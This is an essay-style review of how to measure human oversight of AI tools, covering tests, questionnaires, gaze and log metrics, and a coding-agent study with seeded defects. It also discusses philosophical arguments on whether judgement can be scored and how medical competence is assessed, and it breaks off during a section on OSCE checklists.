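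Sergeeva and Sergeeva review the usual objections to critical thinking tests. A multiple-choice answer may not reveal the reasoning that led to it, while essay grading is subjective and the graders may lack expertise in critical thinking. Formal courses in critical thinking also produce only small gains in test scores, and the scores alone can't show whether the courses are ineffective or the tests fail to measure what students learn.

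The first objection has a good answer, though it takes a lot of work. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Critical Thinking* describes a test by Stephen Norris and Ruth King of how well people judge the believability of observation reports. Norris and King identified 31 principles, such as that observations tend to be more believable than inferences drawn from them. They wrote questions that each depended on exactly one principle, asked about 100 students why they had chosen their answers, and revised the questions until right answers generally came from good thinking and wrong answers from poor thinking. So a multiple-choice score can reflect a thinking process if somebody has checked that it does. However, the test covers only one narrow skill, and a comparable test for radiologists who oversee AI would need its own principles and interviews.

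Even a well-validated test measures only what someone can do in an exam, but advocates of process measures care about what that person does at work. Sergeeva and Sergeeva argue that thinking critically takes effort and that people tend to settle for the least effort that produces an acceptable answer. If an AI tool keeps being right, a radiologist with an excellent test score may stop checking its output by the fortieth scan of a shift.

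### Asking people how they thought

Questionnaires are cheap and easy to use, and they can cover thinking that leaves no trace in the work. Sergeeva and Sergeeva doubt the answers, partly because people mean different things by the same words. They also cite research on ageing in which older people perform worse than younger people on laboratory memory tests but report no more everyday lapses of memory and attention. Attitudes are also a poor guide to skill. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports only a weak correlation between the scores of almost 8,000 American students on the California skills test and on a companion questionnaire about their disposition to think critically. It also points out that anyone can guess which answer to "How open-minded are you?" earns the most points. This would be a serious problem if a job depended on the score.

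Lau, Low and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Critical Thinking in Generative Artificial Intelligence Use*, developed a 13-item questionnaire and tested it in six studies with 1,341 people. Its items cover people's tendency to verify AI output, to learn how AI systems work and fail, and to reflect on the wider effects of using them. Scores were fairly stable over one and two weeks, as expected if they reflect a lasting disposition.

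In the final study, 191 adults judged whether 12 statements in a chatbot window were true. Half the statements were false, and only some of the source links worked. Questionnaire scores accounted for about 6 per cent of the variation in accuracy. Where a working link led to relevant evidence, the overall score did not reliably predict correct judgments, although the part of the questionnaire about verification did, weakly. Most such questionnaires have less evidence behind them, but the relationship is far too weak to use for choosing individual overseers.

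Fischer and Schraffenberger propose a different kind of questionnaire, which people fill in about a particular decision made with a decision-support system (DSS). They collected seven existing scales, mostly from education and healthcare, and reworded some of the items. An item for medical students, "I take a closer look at my own habits of thinking", became a statement that the DSS helped the person assess their own habits of thinking. An item about patients' confidence in getting the facts on medication choices became one about confidence in understanding each recommendation. "I am the author of my actions", from a scale on the sense of agency, inspired a statement about feeling that one makes the final decision oneself.

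The rewording also changes what the questionnaire measures. Fischer and Schraffenberger considered both "I evaluated the machine recommendation" and "The DSS helped me to evaluate the recommendation", and recommended focusing on the second, since people need information from the system to evaluate its advice. That makes sense for comparing software, but it would be a strange way to grade people, since a radiologist who checked a scan thoroughly without the tool's help would have to disagree with the statement. Fischer and Schraffenberger also acknowledged that confidence items could reward overconfidence, and suggested balancing them with items about reflection and alternatives.

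Fischer and Schraffenberger present their questionnaire as a starting point. Developing a scale involves generating items, assembling and trimming them, and then testing whether the result is reliable and valid. They have completed only the first step, so it is unknown whether people who score higher would be better overseers.

Lee and colleagues studied real work on a larger scale, surveying 319 people in a wide range of occupations who used generative AI at work at least once a week. Each described three examples, ideally one in which the tool created something, one in which it supplied information and one in which it gave advice, and 936 examples were usable. For each example, participants said yes or no to whether they had thought critically, and explained why. They also rated their confidence in themselves and in the AI, and said whether each of Bloom's six activities took more or less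 effort with the tool than without it.

Participants reported thinking critically in 555 of the 936 examples, or 59 per cent. The odds of reporting critical thinking were roughly halved with each extra point of confidence in the AI on a five-point scale, and about 30 per cent higher with each extra point of confidence in one's own ability to do the task. Most participants also reported that AI made thinking take less effort. Even for evaluating and checking quality, the activity closest to oversight, participants reported less effort in 55 per cent of the examples to which it applied.

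Reports of "less effort" don't necessarily mean that AI makes people think less. Lee and colleagues list four possible explanations: people may have done the same thinking with better support, handed some of it to the AI, done less of it overall, or confused the effort of the task with the effort of thinking about it. They found signs of this confusion in the written answers, particularly when participants were happy with the AI's output. The survey also can't show that confidence in AI causes people to think less, because they may reasonably check less when they use AI for things it does well.

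The survey can support claims about what people notice and what reasons they give. Forty-four participants cited a lack of time, including a sales representative with a daily quota and little room to "ponder over the result". Fifty-eight described difficulty inspecting the AI's answers, for instance because they didn't know the subject well enough. A hospital would want to know these things, and a log of clicks wouldn't reveal them. But nobody checked whether the AI's output was right in any of the 936 examples, so the survey can't show whether the thinking people reported caught any errors.

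### Logs, gaze and bodily signals

Sergeeva and Sergeeva conclude that a better measure should not rely solely on a distant end result or on people's own reports, and that it should register changes during the decision as well as at the end. Logs and sensors look promising because they produce a continuous record without anyone having to answer questions. Researchers could also ask overseers to think aloud or write down their reasons, but those methods have their own problems.

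Eye-tracking studies mostly count *fixations*, the moments when the eyes rest on one spot, and *saccades*, the quick jumps between them. The table lists common instruments, along with other causes that could produce the same readings.

| Instrument | What it records | Typical score | What else could affect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction log | Clicks, typing, prompts, time | Counts, rates and durations | Habit, typing skill, slow software |
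| Eye tracker | Where the eyes rest and jump | Fixations per minute, saccade length | Screen layout, difficulty of the text |
| Pupil camera | Width of the pupil | Dilation, as a sign of mental effort | Brightness of the screen or room |
| Electroencephalography (EEG) | Electrical activity at the scalp | Indices of engagement or workload | Blinks and muscle movement |
| Pulse sensor | Blood flow under the skin | Heart rate and its variability | Exercise, stress, caffeine |

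Fischer and Schraffenberger consider EEG and pupil measurement too demanding for routine use because both require special equipment and expertise. Interpreting a score is harder than collecting it. *GazeCopilot* (2025), which feeds a programmer's gaze data to a coding assistant, defines mean saccade length as the average distance between successive gaze points on a screen 1,920 pixels wide. A long average could mean that someone is comparing two distant parts of the screen or that she has stopped reading and is looking around. A radiologist who carefully compares a highlighted region with the opposite side of the brain would also move her eyes a long way.

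Logs have the same weakness. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tested features designed to make people think before they accept an AI's plan. One feature asked participants to examine the assumptions behind at least one step of the plan before continuing. Participants attempted several of these prompts on average, which the paper interprets as active engagement because only one was required. That is plausible, but someone who clicked through them all without much thought would have the same count.

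*From Gaze to Guidance* (2026) reduces conversations with an AI reading assistant to yes-or-no codes, including whether the reader reflected. It gives comments or observations about the paragraph as an example of reflection. A talkative reader could easily be coded as reflecting after a superficial remark, while a quiet reader who had thought hard about the paragraph might not be.

### Programmers checking a coding agent

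Testing whether any of these measures identifies good oversight requires cases in which the right answer is known. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) compared many of these measures in one experiment on AI coding agents, which write and edit code with little step-by-step direction.

Dissanayake and colleagues began by interviewing 12 regular users of generative AI. Several described conversing with the AI without evaluating anything, for example replying only "yes", "no" or "this did not work, fix this". Some deliberately checked less because the stakes were low. Others realised only afterwards that they hadn't checked enough, including one who found that an article the AI had cited didn't exist. The interviewees associated short prompts with careless use, but someone who knows exactly what they want may also write a short prompt. The researchers therefore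 decided to record many signals instead of choosing one in advance.

In the main experiment, 36 programmers aged 19 to 35 each completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent, in two rounds of three. Each round had one task where the agent's code was correct, one with a *silent defect* and one with a visible failure. Code with a silent defect was wrong but passed the automatic checks that participants had to run before handing in their work. Code with a visible failure didn't pass them, and a comment explained what was wrong. The instructions warned participants that the checks covered only basic functions. After the first round, participants saw how their solutions had done.

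One task was to add up a gym member's charges and refunds, and the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example might not expose the mistake, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should then be zero.

Dissanayake and colleagues measured three kinds of oversight:

- *Perceived oversight* is how well people think they checked, which participants rated from 1 to 5 for confidence in the solution and for thoroughness.
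- *Behavioural oversight* is what they visibly did to check, such as inspecting the code, rereading the requirements, running their own tests or questioning the agent.
- *Effective oversight* is whether they found and fixed the defect.

Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with a usable result (39 per cent). The rate ranged from 8 per cent on the hardest task to 75 per cent on the refund task. Self-described beginners fixed about 17 per cent, intermediate programmers 39 per cent and advanced programmers 57 per cent, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. Dissanayake and colleagues say that participants readily identified the visible failures but give no rate for fixing them. These failures were hard to ignore because participants could not hand in a task until the checks passed.

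Participants' confidence ratings were almost useless as a warning sign. They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 on 34 of the 43 silent-defect tasks they got wrong, and seeing their first-round results did not noticeably improve their calibration. Thoroughness ratings were more informative, but only for comparing one person's work across tasks. Sixteen participants fixed one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough on the one they fixed. People who generally rated themselves high did not reliably check more than people who rated themselves low. A manager couldn't use the ratings to rank staff, though a drop below someone's usual rating might be a reason to look again.

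The sensors did worse. Heart and breathing measures from a watch did not reliably distinguish the kinds of task or the successes from the failures, and the pulse readings from the participants' smart glasses were too noisy to use. In the combined data, successful tasks had about 147 fixations per minute, against 167 for failed ones. But the 16 people who fixed one defect and missed the other had about seven more fixations per minute on the task they got right, so an alarm based on the group's average would have misjudged them.

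Some of the log measures distinguished success from failure. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on silent-defect tasks they got right and 5.8 minutes on those they got wrong. Part of the extra time probably went on repairing defects they had found, so time may be partly a result of good oversight and not just a sign of it. Successful tasks also had a larger share of time without typing, 62 per cent against 43 per cent. Typing speed, deletions and cursor movement did not differ between successful and failed tasks. People may have been reading or reasoning during the pauses, although this can't be confirmed from the log. A system that treated constant activity as engagement would have scored them lower for pausing.

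### What activity can stand in for

The most revealing analysis followed each silent-defect task through the steps needed to catch the error. The table shows how many tasks reached each step.

| Step reached | Round 1 (36 tasks) | Round 2 (35 tasks) | Both rounds (71 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checked beyond the required automatic checks | 33 | 32 | 65 |
| Checked a risk related to the task's requirements | 18 | 22 | 40 |
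| Produced evidence that could expose the defect | 15 | 20 | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 11 | 19 | 30 |
| Fixed the defect | 10 | 18 | 28 |

The last row includes two defects that participants fixed without going through all the earlier steps. Participants did some extra checking on 92 per cent of the tasks, so nearly everyone would have passed on a score for "checked the output", including most of those who handed in broken code. On 23 tasks, the checking was generic, such as rerunning the existing example or asking the agent to review its own work. On five others, the participant produced evidence of the defect but didn't see what it meant.

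The comparison between rounds is even stronger evidence against using activity as a proxy. The share of tasks with extra checking stayed the same, but the share in which participants recognised the defect rose from 31 to 54 per cent. A log that counted checks would have shown no improvement. The improvement may not last outside the experiment, since one participant said the first-round results made him suspect a trap.

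Scrutiny also seems to fade quickly after a visible failure. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after one, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive. If it holds up, a single assessment could give very different results depending on what the overseer saw just before it.

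The experiment supports the claim that decision scores are too coarse. All 43 failures would get the same score, but someone who ran only generic checks needs to learn where code tends to break, while someone who misread good evidence needs to learn to interpret it. The experiment gives less support to the hope of catching lapses as they happen. Dissanayake and colleagues say their findings don't establish reliable real-time detection, and the tasks were short exercises with planted errors, not large projects.

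They also conclude that no single proxy, including final correctness, captures oversight. Yet they relied on correctness to find out which other measures were informative. Without knowing which defects participants had fixed, they couldn't have shown that confidence was misleading or that pauses were a good sign. Process measures therefore complement decision scores but can't replace them, at least until someone validates the process measures against cases with known answers.

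The study's best process measure is also hard to apply in ordinary work, where nobody knows in advance what the defect is and so can't judge whether a test could expose it. An observer could still judge whether a check addressed one of the task's stated requirements, which is a weaker standard but doesn't depend on a planted error. Software can't easily make that judgement from counts of clicks or keystrokes. Dissanayake and colleagues had to read participants' messages and the code they ran, and sometimes watch video, to work out what a person was trying to do. When a second researcher independently coded about a quarter of the material, the two researchers agreed 75 per cent of the time.

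## The case that judgement cannot be reduced to a metric

The researchers in the programming experiment had to interpret participants' checks by hand. Several philosophers and sociologists think this difficulty lies in judgement itself, though someone who favours metrics may see it as a technical problem that better software will solve.

Sceptics about oversight metrics have at least four arguments, which they often treat as one. The arguments concern the limits of rules, the limits of what experts can put into words, the way skilled people act, and the difference between a judgement and a frequency. Each needs a separate test, because an argument that judgement is hard to measure, or that current metrics measure something else, may not show that no behavioural metric could capture it.

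### No rule covers every case

Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics* describes practical wisdom as a capacity to reason truly and act well where human goods are at stake. It requires knowledge of particular cases as well as general truths. Someone who knows that chicken is wholesome is more likely to make people healthy than someone who knows that light meats are wholesome but can't tell which meats are light. Particulars become familiar only with experience, so Aristotle thinks a young person can be a good mathematician but not yet practically wise. He describes the final step in practical reasoning as a kind of perception, like seeing that a figure is a triangle.

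Aristotle says that conduct, like health, has "no fixity", so people have to work out what suits the occasion, as doctors and navigators do. He also thinks laws cannot settle some matters in advance. He compares a ruling made for the particular case to the lead measuring strip that builders on Lesbos used, which bent to fit the stone.

*Virtue and Reason* (McDowell, 1979) develops this into an argument against moral codes. A rule that kindness means sparing people's feelings fails when a kind person has to upset someone because somebody else has a right that matters more. Adding an exception for rights fixes that case but not every other. McDowell argues that however subtle the code, its author will eventually meet a case in which applying it mechanically seems wrong, even though she hasn't changed her mind about what kindness requires.

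A hospital could have the same trouble with a rule that radiologists must send an urgent alert whenever the AI tool finds blood. A patient who had brain surgery yesterday may well have some blood on the scan, and an alert would waste the surgeons' time. So the hospital adds an exception for the amount of blood expected after surgery. Then a patient comes back with slightly more than that, and she is harder to wake than she was that morning. Deciding how much blood is "expected" now takes the same judgement the hospital wanted the rule to replace. McDowell similarly says in a footnote that any universal formula will contain terms that raise hard cases of their own.

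A longer rulebook wouldn't solve this. In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein asks how a rule can show anyone what to do next. McDowell retells his example of a pupil who learns to add 2, writes the series correctly up to 1000, and then continues with 1004 and 1008. The pupil can't see his mistake, and his earlier numbers fit what he is doing now, since any finite run of examples fits many continuations. Telling him how to interpret the rule may not help, because he could misread that too. Wittgenstein concludes that there must be a way of grasping a rule that isn't a further interpretation, and that people show it when they follow the rule or break it. They learn it through examples, practice and correction, and if pressed to justify what they do, they eventually run out of reasons.

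Applied to oversight, the argument runs:

1. Good oversight means responding rightly to each case, including cases that nobody foresaw.
2. Any finite set of rules will give the wrong response to some case, or will contain terms that take judgement to apply.
3. So no finite set of rules defines good oversight.
4. A metric with a fixed scoring rule is a finite set of rules, so no such metric defines good oversight.

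This conclusion is narrower than it looks, because people can detect a quality they can't define. McDowell's own account depends on this. He thinks we can rely on a kind person to act kindly when the situation requires it, so a person's actions are evidence of whether they are kind. Similarly, an examiner who knows the right response to each of 200 scans can score a radiologist without a theory of what those responses have in common.

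Wittgenstein's example of the pupil doesn't show that a good record is useless as a guide to the next case. McDowell says the argument isn't sceptical and leaves our confidence in other people's next steps intact. If it ruled out tests of judgement, it would also rule out tests of arithmetic.

The second premise can also be disputed. A rule can name something that always counts, such as a visible bleed, and leave open how much it counts in a given case. McDowell disagrees because he thinks that once a truly virtuous person sees what matters, the less important considerations stop being reasons for her, so she doesn't weigh them at all. But this is a very demanding idea of virtue. A radiologist who weighs the risk of a missed bleed against the harm of a needless alert doesn't obviously fall short as an overseer.

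The argument does reveal problems for anyone designing a test. One is that, in cases like the discharge letter, only another clinician's judgement can supply the right answers. McDowell accepts that argument will not settle every disagreement over such judgements.

The other problem is choosing which cases to include in the test. Aristotle says that generalisations about conduct hold "for the most part", so an overseer who follows them can score well on average. But a hospital wants an overseer largely for the exceptions. If the usual protocol misleads on one scan in 200, a test of 100 randomly chosen scans has a 61 per cent chance of including no such scan.

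The uncodifiability of judgement is therefore good reason to think that oversight competence is hard to measure. It also counts against metrics that reward following a checklist, since they measure obedience to a code. It leaves open whether some other behavioural metric could capture judgement.

### Knowing more than one can say

A hospital that accepts its rulebook will always be incomplete might ask its best radiologists what they look for. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi thought that such answers would be incomplete too. *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) starts from the observation that people know more than they can tell. Most people, for example, can pick out a face they know from thousands of others but can't say how. Polanyi argued that we rely on many small clues while focusing on the whole they make up. If we focus on the clues instead, we may lose the whole, as a pianist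 may stumble when she thinks about her fingers.

Polanyi argues that a witness can't tell us everything she knows about a face, even with help from the police. They can give her a large collection of pictures of noses, mouths and other features to rebuild the face from, but she still has to match the pictures to the face she remembers, and she can't say how she does that.

Michael Polanyi's *Personal Knowledge* (1958) describes a medical student on a course about chest X-rays. The radiologist points out features of the lungs, but the student can see only the heart and ribs, and suspects the experts of making things up. After a few weeks of looking and listening, he begins to see the lungs, which no definition could have enabled him to do on the first day.

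One argument against metrics is that experts rely on knowledge they can't state, while assessments usually rely on stated criteria and so leave out part of what experts know. Suppose an AI tool rates a scan as almost certainly clear, but a radiologist feels that something is wrong and asks for another scan, which shows a bleed. When a form asks for her reasons, she can only write that the first scan "looked off", so she gets no points if the hospital awards them for citing recognised signs.

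If a hospital counts correct overrides, someone who overrides the AI correctly gets full credit even if she can't explain why. Polanyi's evidence for tacit knowledge is that people recognise faces, and an examiner can measure how well they do it by showing them faces. So people's actions can show knowledge they can't put into words, though experiments would have to test how much of it they show.

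The sociologist Harry Collins, in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), distinguishes three reasons why knowledge goes unstated. *Relational* tacit knowledge is what people could state but haven't, perhaps because they want to keep it secret or don't realise that others lack it. In the early 1970s, Collins studied laboratories trying to build a new kind of laser and found that none succeeded using published papers alone. In a hospital, the senior staff might all know that the AI tool misreads scans from one ageing machine without having written it down. An examiner who asks them can add scans from that machine to the test.

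*Somatic* tacit knowledge depends on the human body and brain. Polanyi worked out a rule that cyclists unknowingly follow to keep their balance: for a given angle of imbalance, the curvature of the path should be inversely proportional to the square of the speed. Nobody learns to cycle by reading this rule, and Collins points out that this is because people are too slow to apply it while riding. On a small asteroid, where a bicycle would topple very slowly, a rider might have time to follow written instructions. Spotting a faint change of shade on a scan is probably a skill of this kind. Questionnaires and written reasons will largely miss it, but a test on real scans can detect it.

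*Collective* tacit knowledge belongs to a society, and people acquire it by living or working in that society. A cyclist in traffic, for example, needs balance and a feel for what drivers in that town expect of her. Collins considers this the strongest kind of tacit knowledge, since nobody knows how to put it into words or build it into a machine. An overseer needs a good deal of it to know that a certain surgeon means "within the hour" when he writes "please review", or which doubts her colleagues would want to hear about. An outsider couldn't write the answer key for a test of this knowledge, and a key written by insiders would go out of date as the department's habits changed.

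Relational knowledge therefore makes measurement harder only until somebody asks about it. Somatic knowledge supports the claim that some current measures, particularly self-reports and scored explanations, measure something other than competence. Collective knowledge supports the same claim about standardised tests bought from outside the hospital. Of the three, it comes closest to ruling out fixed metrics, but a colleague who shares the knowledge can often see whether the radiologist is acting on it.

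Yuan (2026), in *Tacit Signal Infrastructure*, argues that experts sense weak signals, such as growing tension or a loss of coherence, before any formal indicator appears. Task logs, performance indicators and short records of interaction often miss these signals. But Yuan proposes more measurement, with AI systems recording the signals over long periods and experts checking the interpretations, so that the signals might become "partially computable" without fixed rules. This is a vision paper, so the idea still needs testing. Part of it would be easy to test, because experts could log dated warnings when they sense trouble early, and researchers could later count how many came true.

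### Skill without deliberation

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, an applied mathematician, went further than Polanyi. They argued that an expert usually isn't following any rules, even ones she can't state. *Mind over Machine* (1986) describes five stages in learning a skill. For a radiologist who checks an AI tool, they might look like this:

| Stage | How the person works | Checking the tool |
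|---|---|---|
| Novice | Applies rules to features that need no experience to recognise | Rechecks every scan that the tool scores between 20 and 80 per cent |
| Advanced beginner | Also uses features that she has learned to recognise from examples | Notices the streaks that a patient's movement leaves on a scan |
| Competent | Chooses a plan that tells her what to attend to, and feels responsible for the result | Decides to concentrate on head injuries, and is upset when she misses a bleed |
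| Proficient | Sees at once what matters, then works out what to do | Sees that an output is wrong, then considers whether to override it or ask for another scan |
| Expert | Sees at once what matters and what to do | Overrides it |

In the Dreyfuses' driving example, a proficient driver who comes to a bend in the rain senses that she is going too fast, then decides whether to brake or just ease off the accelerator. An expert eases off without deciding to. The Dreyfuses also had a strong chess player add up numbers that he heard about once a second while playing at five seconds a move. He still more than held his own against a slightly weaker master.

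The argument against metrics is that explicit rules and step-by-step checks belong mainly to the early stages of skill, so a metric that gives credit for them will rate an expert below a merely competent colleague. Suppose an expert reviewing a scan overrides a bad output after four seconds, and the log records one glance and one click. Her colleague takes two minutes over the same scan, zooms in three times and completes a checklist. The colleague will get the higher score for engagement, even if only the expert was right.

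This is a serious objection to many process measures, but it does not apply to decision scores. The Dreyfuses' chess masters count as masters because they win. Acting smoothly without deliberation is not enough to show expertise, because a radiologist who clicks "accept" out of habit does the same. Expertise and automation bias may feel much the same to the person and look the same in a log. The obvious way to tell them apart is to include some scans that the tool got wrong. Speed is not a reliable guide either, since the programmers generally took longer on the silent defects they fixed, although few of them were experts. The Dreyfus model therefore supports the claim that activity metrics measure something other than competence, but not the claim that every behavioural metric must fail.

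If experts act without reasons in mind, it is unclear what overseers should write when a form asks for their reasons. Hubert Dreyfus defended a similar view against McDowell in an exchange that began with a 2005 lecture and continued in the journal *Inquiry* in 2007. He argued that skilled action at its best involves no conceptual thought, and that thinking about it can spoil it. One of his examples was Chuck Knoblauch, a New York Yankees baseball player who began to botch easy throws to first base, apparently because he had time to think about them. He could still make difficult throws when he had to react immediately. If Dreyfus is right, asking a radiologist for reasons may disrupt her work or lead her to invent them afterwards.

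McDowell replied that Knoblauch's trouble shows what can happen when someone steps back from what he is doing, not that reason plays no part when he is absorbed in it. McDowell had already distinguished practical reason from practical reasoning in 1979. A person can act for a reason that she didn't work out beforehand, and reconstruct it afterwards. Suppose she misses a party to comfort a friend in trouble. She acted because her friend was in trouble, even if she never weighed that against the party. She could have acted on many other facts about the evening, but this one stood out. In the same way, a radiologist may notice a pale rim along the skull among dozens of other features, override the tool at once, and point to the rim when somebody asks why.

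This reply makes it reasonable to ask overseers for reasons, provided that the form lets a radiologist, for example, mark a region of the scan and write "this" without citing a general rule. McDowell thinks that such an appeal can persuade without proving anything, and that it may end with "But don't you see?" He doesn't show that the reason the radiologist gives afterwards is the one that led to her judgement, which is a question for psychology. The Dreyfuses thought that experts do examine their intuitions critically when they have time and a lot is at stake, and a radiologist who is about to contradict an AI tool is often in that position.

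### Reasons and frequencies

Some philosophers would object to scoring judgement even if a metric left nothing out, because they think a score and a judgement are different kinds of thing. Wilfrid Sellars provided the basis for this view in *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind* (1956). He argued that saying someone knows something places her in "the logical space of reasons", where people justify what they say, as well as describing her state. On his view, someone who reliably says "green" when she sees a green object in good light knows that the object is green only if she also understands that her saying so in these conditions is good evidence that it is.

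In *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Brian Cantwell Smith draws a related distinction between *reckoning*, the kind of calculation computers excel at, and *judgement*, deliberative thought that rests on ethical commitment and responsible action. Smith thinks AI systems can reckon superbly without judging, because nothing matters to them. His distinction also suggests an argument about metrics. A person judges in light of reasons and what is at stake, so we can ask whether her judgement was justified and hold her responsible for it. A score records how often her responses matched a key, but not what she had reason to do, so it can't amount to judgement however many responses it covers.

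A radiologist who accepts a correct AI output while reading her messages has got the case right but hasn't judged it. Similarly, Aristotle says that someone can produce something grammatical by chance or at another person's suggestion, but is a grammarian only if it comes from his own knowledge of grammar. He also denies that a person has deliberated well if he reaches the right conclusion through a false premise.

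A metric can track judgement without defining it or being the same thing, just as a doctor can use a thermometer reading to check for a fever. If people who judge well make more correct decisions across a varied set of cases, their scores are evidence of judgement. Chance or the tool's suggestion can easily explain one right answer, but they are a poor explanation for a long run of them, particularly when the tool's suggestions were wrong.

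Frequencies can also show whether someone responds to reasons. An examiner could show a radiologist the same ambiguous scan twice, months apart, and mention only once that the patient takes blood thinners, which make bleeding more dangerous. In other pairs, the examiner could change an irrelevant detail, such as the patient's name. If the radiologist is more cautious when told about blood thinners and ignores the names, she is probably responding to a reason.

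Yuan (2026), in *Modelling Expert Cognition Beyond Behaviour*, is less optimistic about inferring thought from action, because similar actions can come from different reasoning. In Yuan's model, external constraints (C) and an expert's commitments (I) produce inner tensions. These settle into values, which in turn produce the action (A):

A = h(g(f(C, I)))

Yuan takes this to imply that behaviour alone is insufficient for reconstructing expert thinking. That conclusion needs the further premise that experts who think differently could act the same in every case. Two radiologists, one committed to speed and the other to caution, may do the same thing with an easy scan, but if they would treat some other scan differently, varying C will eventually reveal the difference. The formula is a good reason not to infer much from a single decision, but a much weaker reason to distrust a well-chosen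 set of decisions.

Some philosophers also reject Sellars's starting point. Alvin Goldman argued in 1979 that a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process, even if the believer can't defend it. If he is correct, how often someone gets the answer right is much closer to what matters.

The objection is more persuasive as a point about responsibility. Aristotle observes that in a craft, someone who makes a mistake on purpose is better than someone who makes it unwillingly, but that in practical wisdom the reverse is true. Oversight has something of both. A radiologist who can spot a bleed and knowingly ignores it still has the craft, but a hospital would not want her as an overseer. If she knows she is being tested, she will probably try hard, and her score will reflect her craft. Errors seeded without her knowledge come closer to showing whether she uses that craft in ordinary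 work.

Whether this argument supports the strongest sceptical claim depends on what "capture" means. If a metric has to be a judgement or bear responsibility for one, no behavioural metric could capture judgement, because no frequency is itself a judgement and a hospital can't hold a score responsible for a patient's death. But the argument doesn't show that metrics can't be used to detect judgement and distinguish better from worse.

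### What a number loses when it travels

Some distrust of metrics comes less from the nature of judgement than from how institutions use numbers. In *Trust in Numbers* (1995), the historian Theodore Porter calls quantification a "technology of distance". People who know and trust each other can often take each other's word, but numbers and fixed procedures become attractive when a decision has to convince strangers, especially ones who suspect favouritism. Porter contrasts Victorian actuaries, who resisted uniform rules by insisting that their work required expert judgement, with the US Army Corps of Engineers, whose cost-benefit analysis became more formal as powerful opponents challenged its projects.

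In *The Limits of Data* (2024), the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen draws on Porter to explain how information loses context when institutions make it easier to share. A detailed description of someone's work makes sense only to readers who know the background. To make it useful to strangers, an institution keeps only what means roughly the same everywhere, as when a teacher's comments on an essay become a grade.

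Suppose the head of a radiology department describes a colleague as superb on injuries, hesitant about scans taken after surgery, and too ready to defer to the AI tool when she works alone at night. A hospital considering hiring her might find it easier to compare her score of 87 per cent with another applicant's 84, but the scores don't show whether the two faced equally difficult scans, or whether she would do as well with different software. The hospital may not even know how the scores were calculated, and the same record of over-reliance can look careful or reckless depending on the denominator used to calculate the rate.

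Leaving out context can also be deliberate. A score that omits the head of department's opinion also omits his prejudices, and a patient who has never met him cannot check his description. A hospital can send more information with the score, such as the mix of cases and the version of the tool, but each addition makes it harder to compare two people at a glance. Porter and Nguyen give good reason to think that a bare score, read far from its source, often measures something other than the competence its readers have in mind. They give much less reason to distrust the same score when the people who ran the test use it.

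Nguyen raises a related worry in *Transparency Is Surveillance* (2022) that experts who must justify themselves to people without their training may start to choose actions that are easy to justify over better ones that aren't. A radiologist whose overrides go to an auditor with no medical training might stop acting on the look of a scan and wait for a sign that the auditor would recognise, which for some patients would come too late. An auditor who can read scans would put less of this pressure on her, but patients would then have to trust two experts instead of one.

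## The case for assessment by expert judges

Supporters of expert assessment agree with the sceptics that no fixed rule identifies good judgement, but they think that someone with good judgement can recognise it in others, and that an institution can collect such opinions carefully enough to act on them. A hospital takes this middle position when it sends overrides to an auditor who can read scans. *Assessing professional competence* (van der Vleuten and Schuwirth, 2005) argues that medical schools have to rely on professional judgement to assess complex abilities, and that the challenge is to make the judging rigorous without "trivialising the content".

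Medicine offers the fullest test of this position. Hospitals regularly decide when a trainee may treat patients alone, and researchers have spent decades checking how good those decisions are.

### Four levels of competence

Miller (1990), in *The assessment of clinical skills/competence/performance*, argued that no single method could cover the whole of medical practice. He arranged what an examiner might assess as a pyramid with four levels, which could apply to a radiologist who checks an AI tool as follows:

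| Level | What the person demonstrates | A test for an overseer |
|---|---|---|
| Knows | Facts | Multiple-choice questions on where the tool tends to fail |
| Knows how | Reasoning about a case on paper | A written case in which the tool's result conflicts with the patient's history |
| Shows how | Performance in a simulation | A session on prepared scans, some with seeded errors |
| Does | Everyday work | A review of her decisions on ordinary shifts |

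A radiologist could know a tool's failure rates and still accept a bad output, so each level of competence needs its own test. The standard critical-thinking tests assess the two lower levels, and most experiments on reliance go no higher than the third. Everyday work is the hardest to assess because nobody controls which cases come up.

The best-known method at the third level is the objective structured clinical examination (OSCE), which Ronald Harden and colleagues first described in 1975. Candidates move through a series of short stations, with a different examiner scoring them at each. A candidate might take a history from an actor at one station and interpret a scan at the next. *Correlation between task-based checklists and global rating scores* attributes the method's success mainly to controlling the patients and examiners and clearly defining the skills being tested.

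Van der Vleuten and Schuwirth disagree. They think OSCEs are reliable because candidates face many cases and many examiners. How well a doctor handles one case is a poor guide to how she will handle the next, so an examiner who sees only one or two learns little. They compared the reliability of several methods by length of testing, on a scale from 0 to 1 where 0.80 is a common minimum:

| Method | 1 hour | 2 hours | 4 hours | 8 hours |
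|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSCE | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| Oral examination on patient cases | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.82 | 0.90 |
| Short discussion of a real patient whom the examiner watched the candidate see | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.96 |

Each row comes from a single study, so the table can't show which method is best. But the less standardised methods did about as well as the OSCE, and every method needed hours of testing. The OSCE figures follow the usual formula for lengthening a test, in which a test with reliability *r*, made *k* times as long, has reliability *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*). With *r* = 0.54 and *k* = 4, this gives 2.16 / 2.62, or 0.82. An assessor would therefore learn more about how well a radiologist oversees an AI tool from many short observations than from one long one, whether or not the observations follow a script.

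### Checklists and overall ratings

An OSCE examiner can score a candidate with a *checklist*, ticking off each required question or action, or with a *global rating*, judging the whole performance on a scale. Checklists can rank people in the wrong order, even though they look more objective.

In *OSCE checklists do not capture increasing levels of expertise* (1999), Hodges, Regehr and colleagues had 14 medical students, 14 trainee family doctors and 14 experienced family doctors each conduct two 15-minute interviews with simulated patients. The experienced doctors got the best global ratings and the worst checklist scores.

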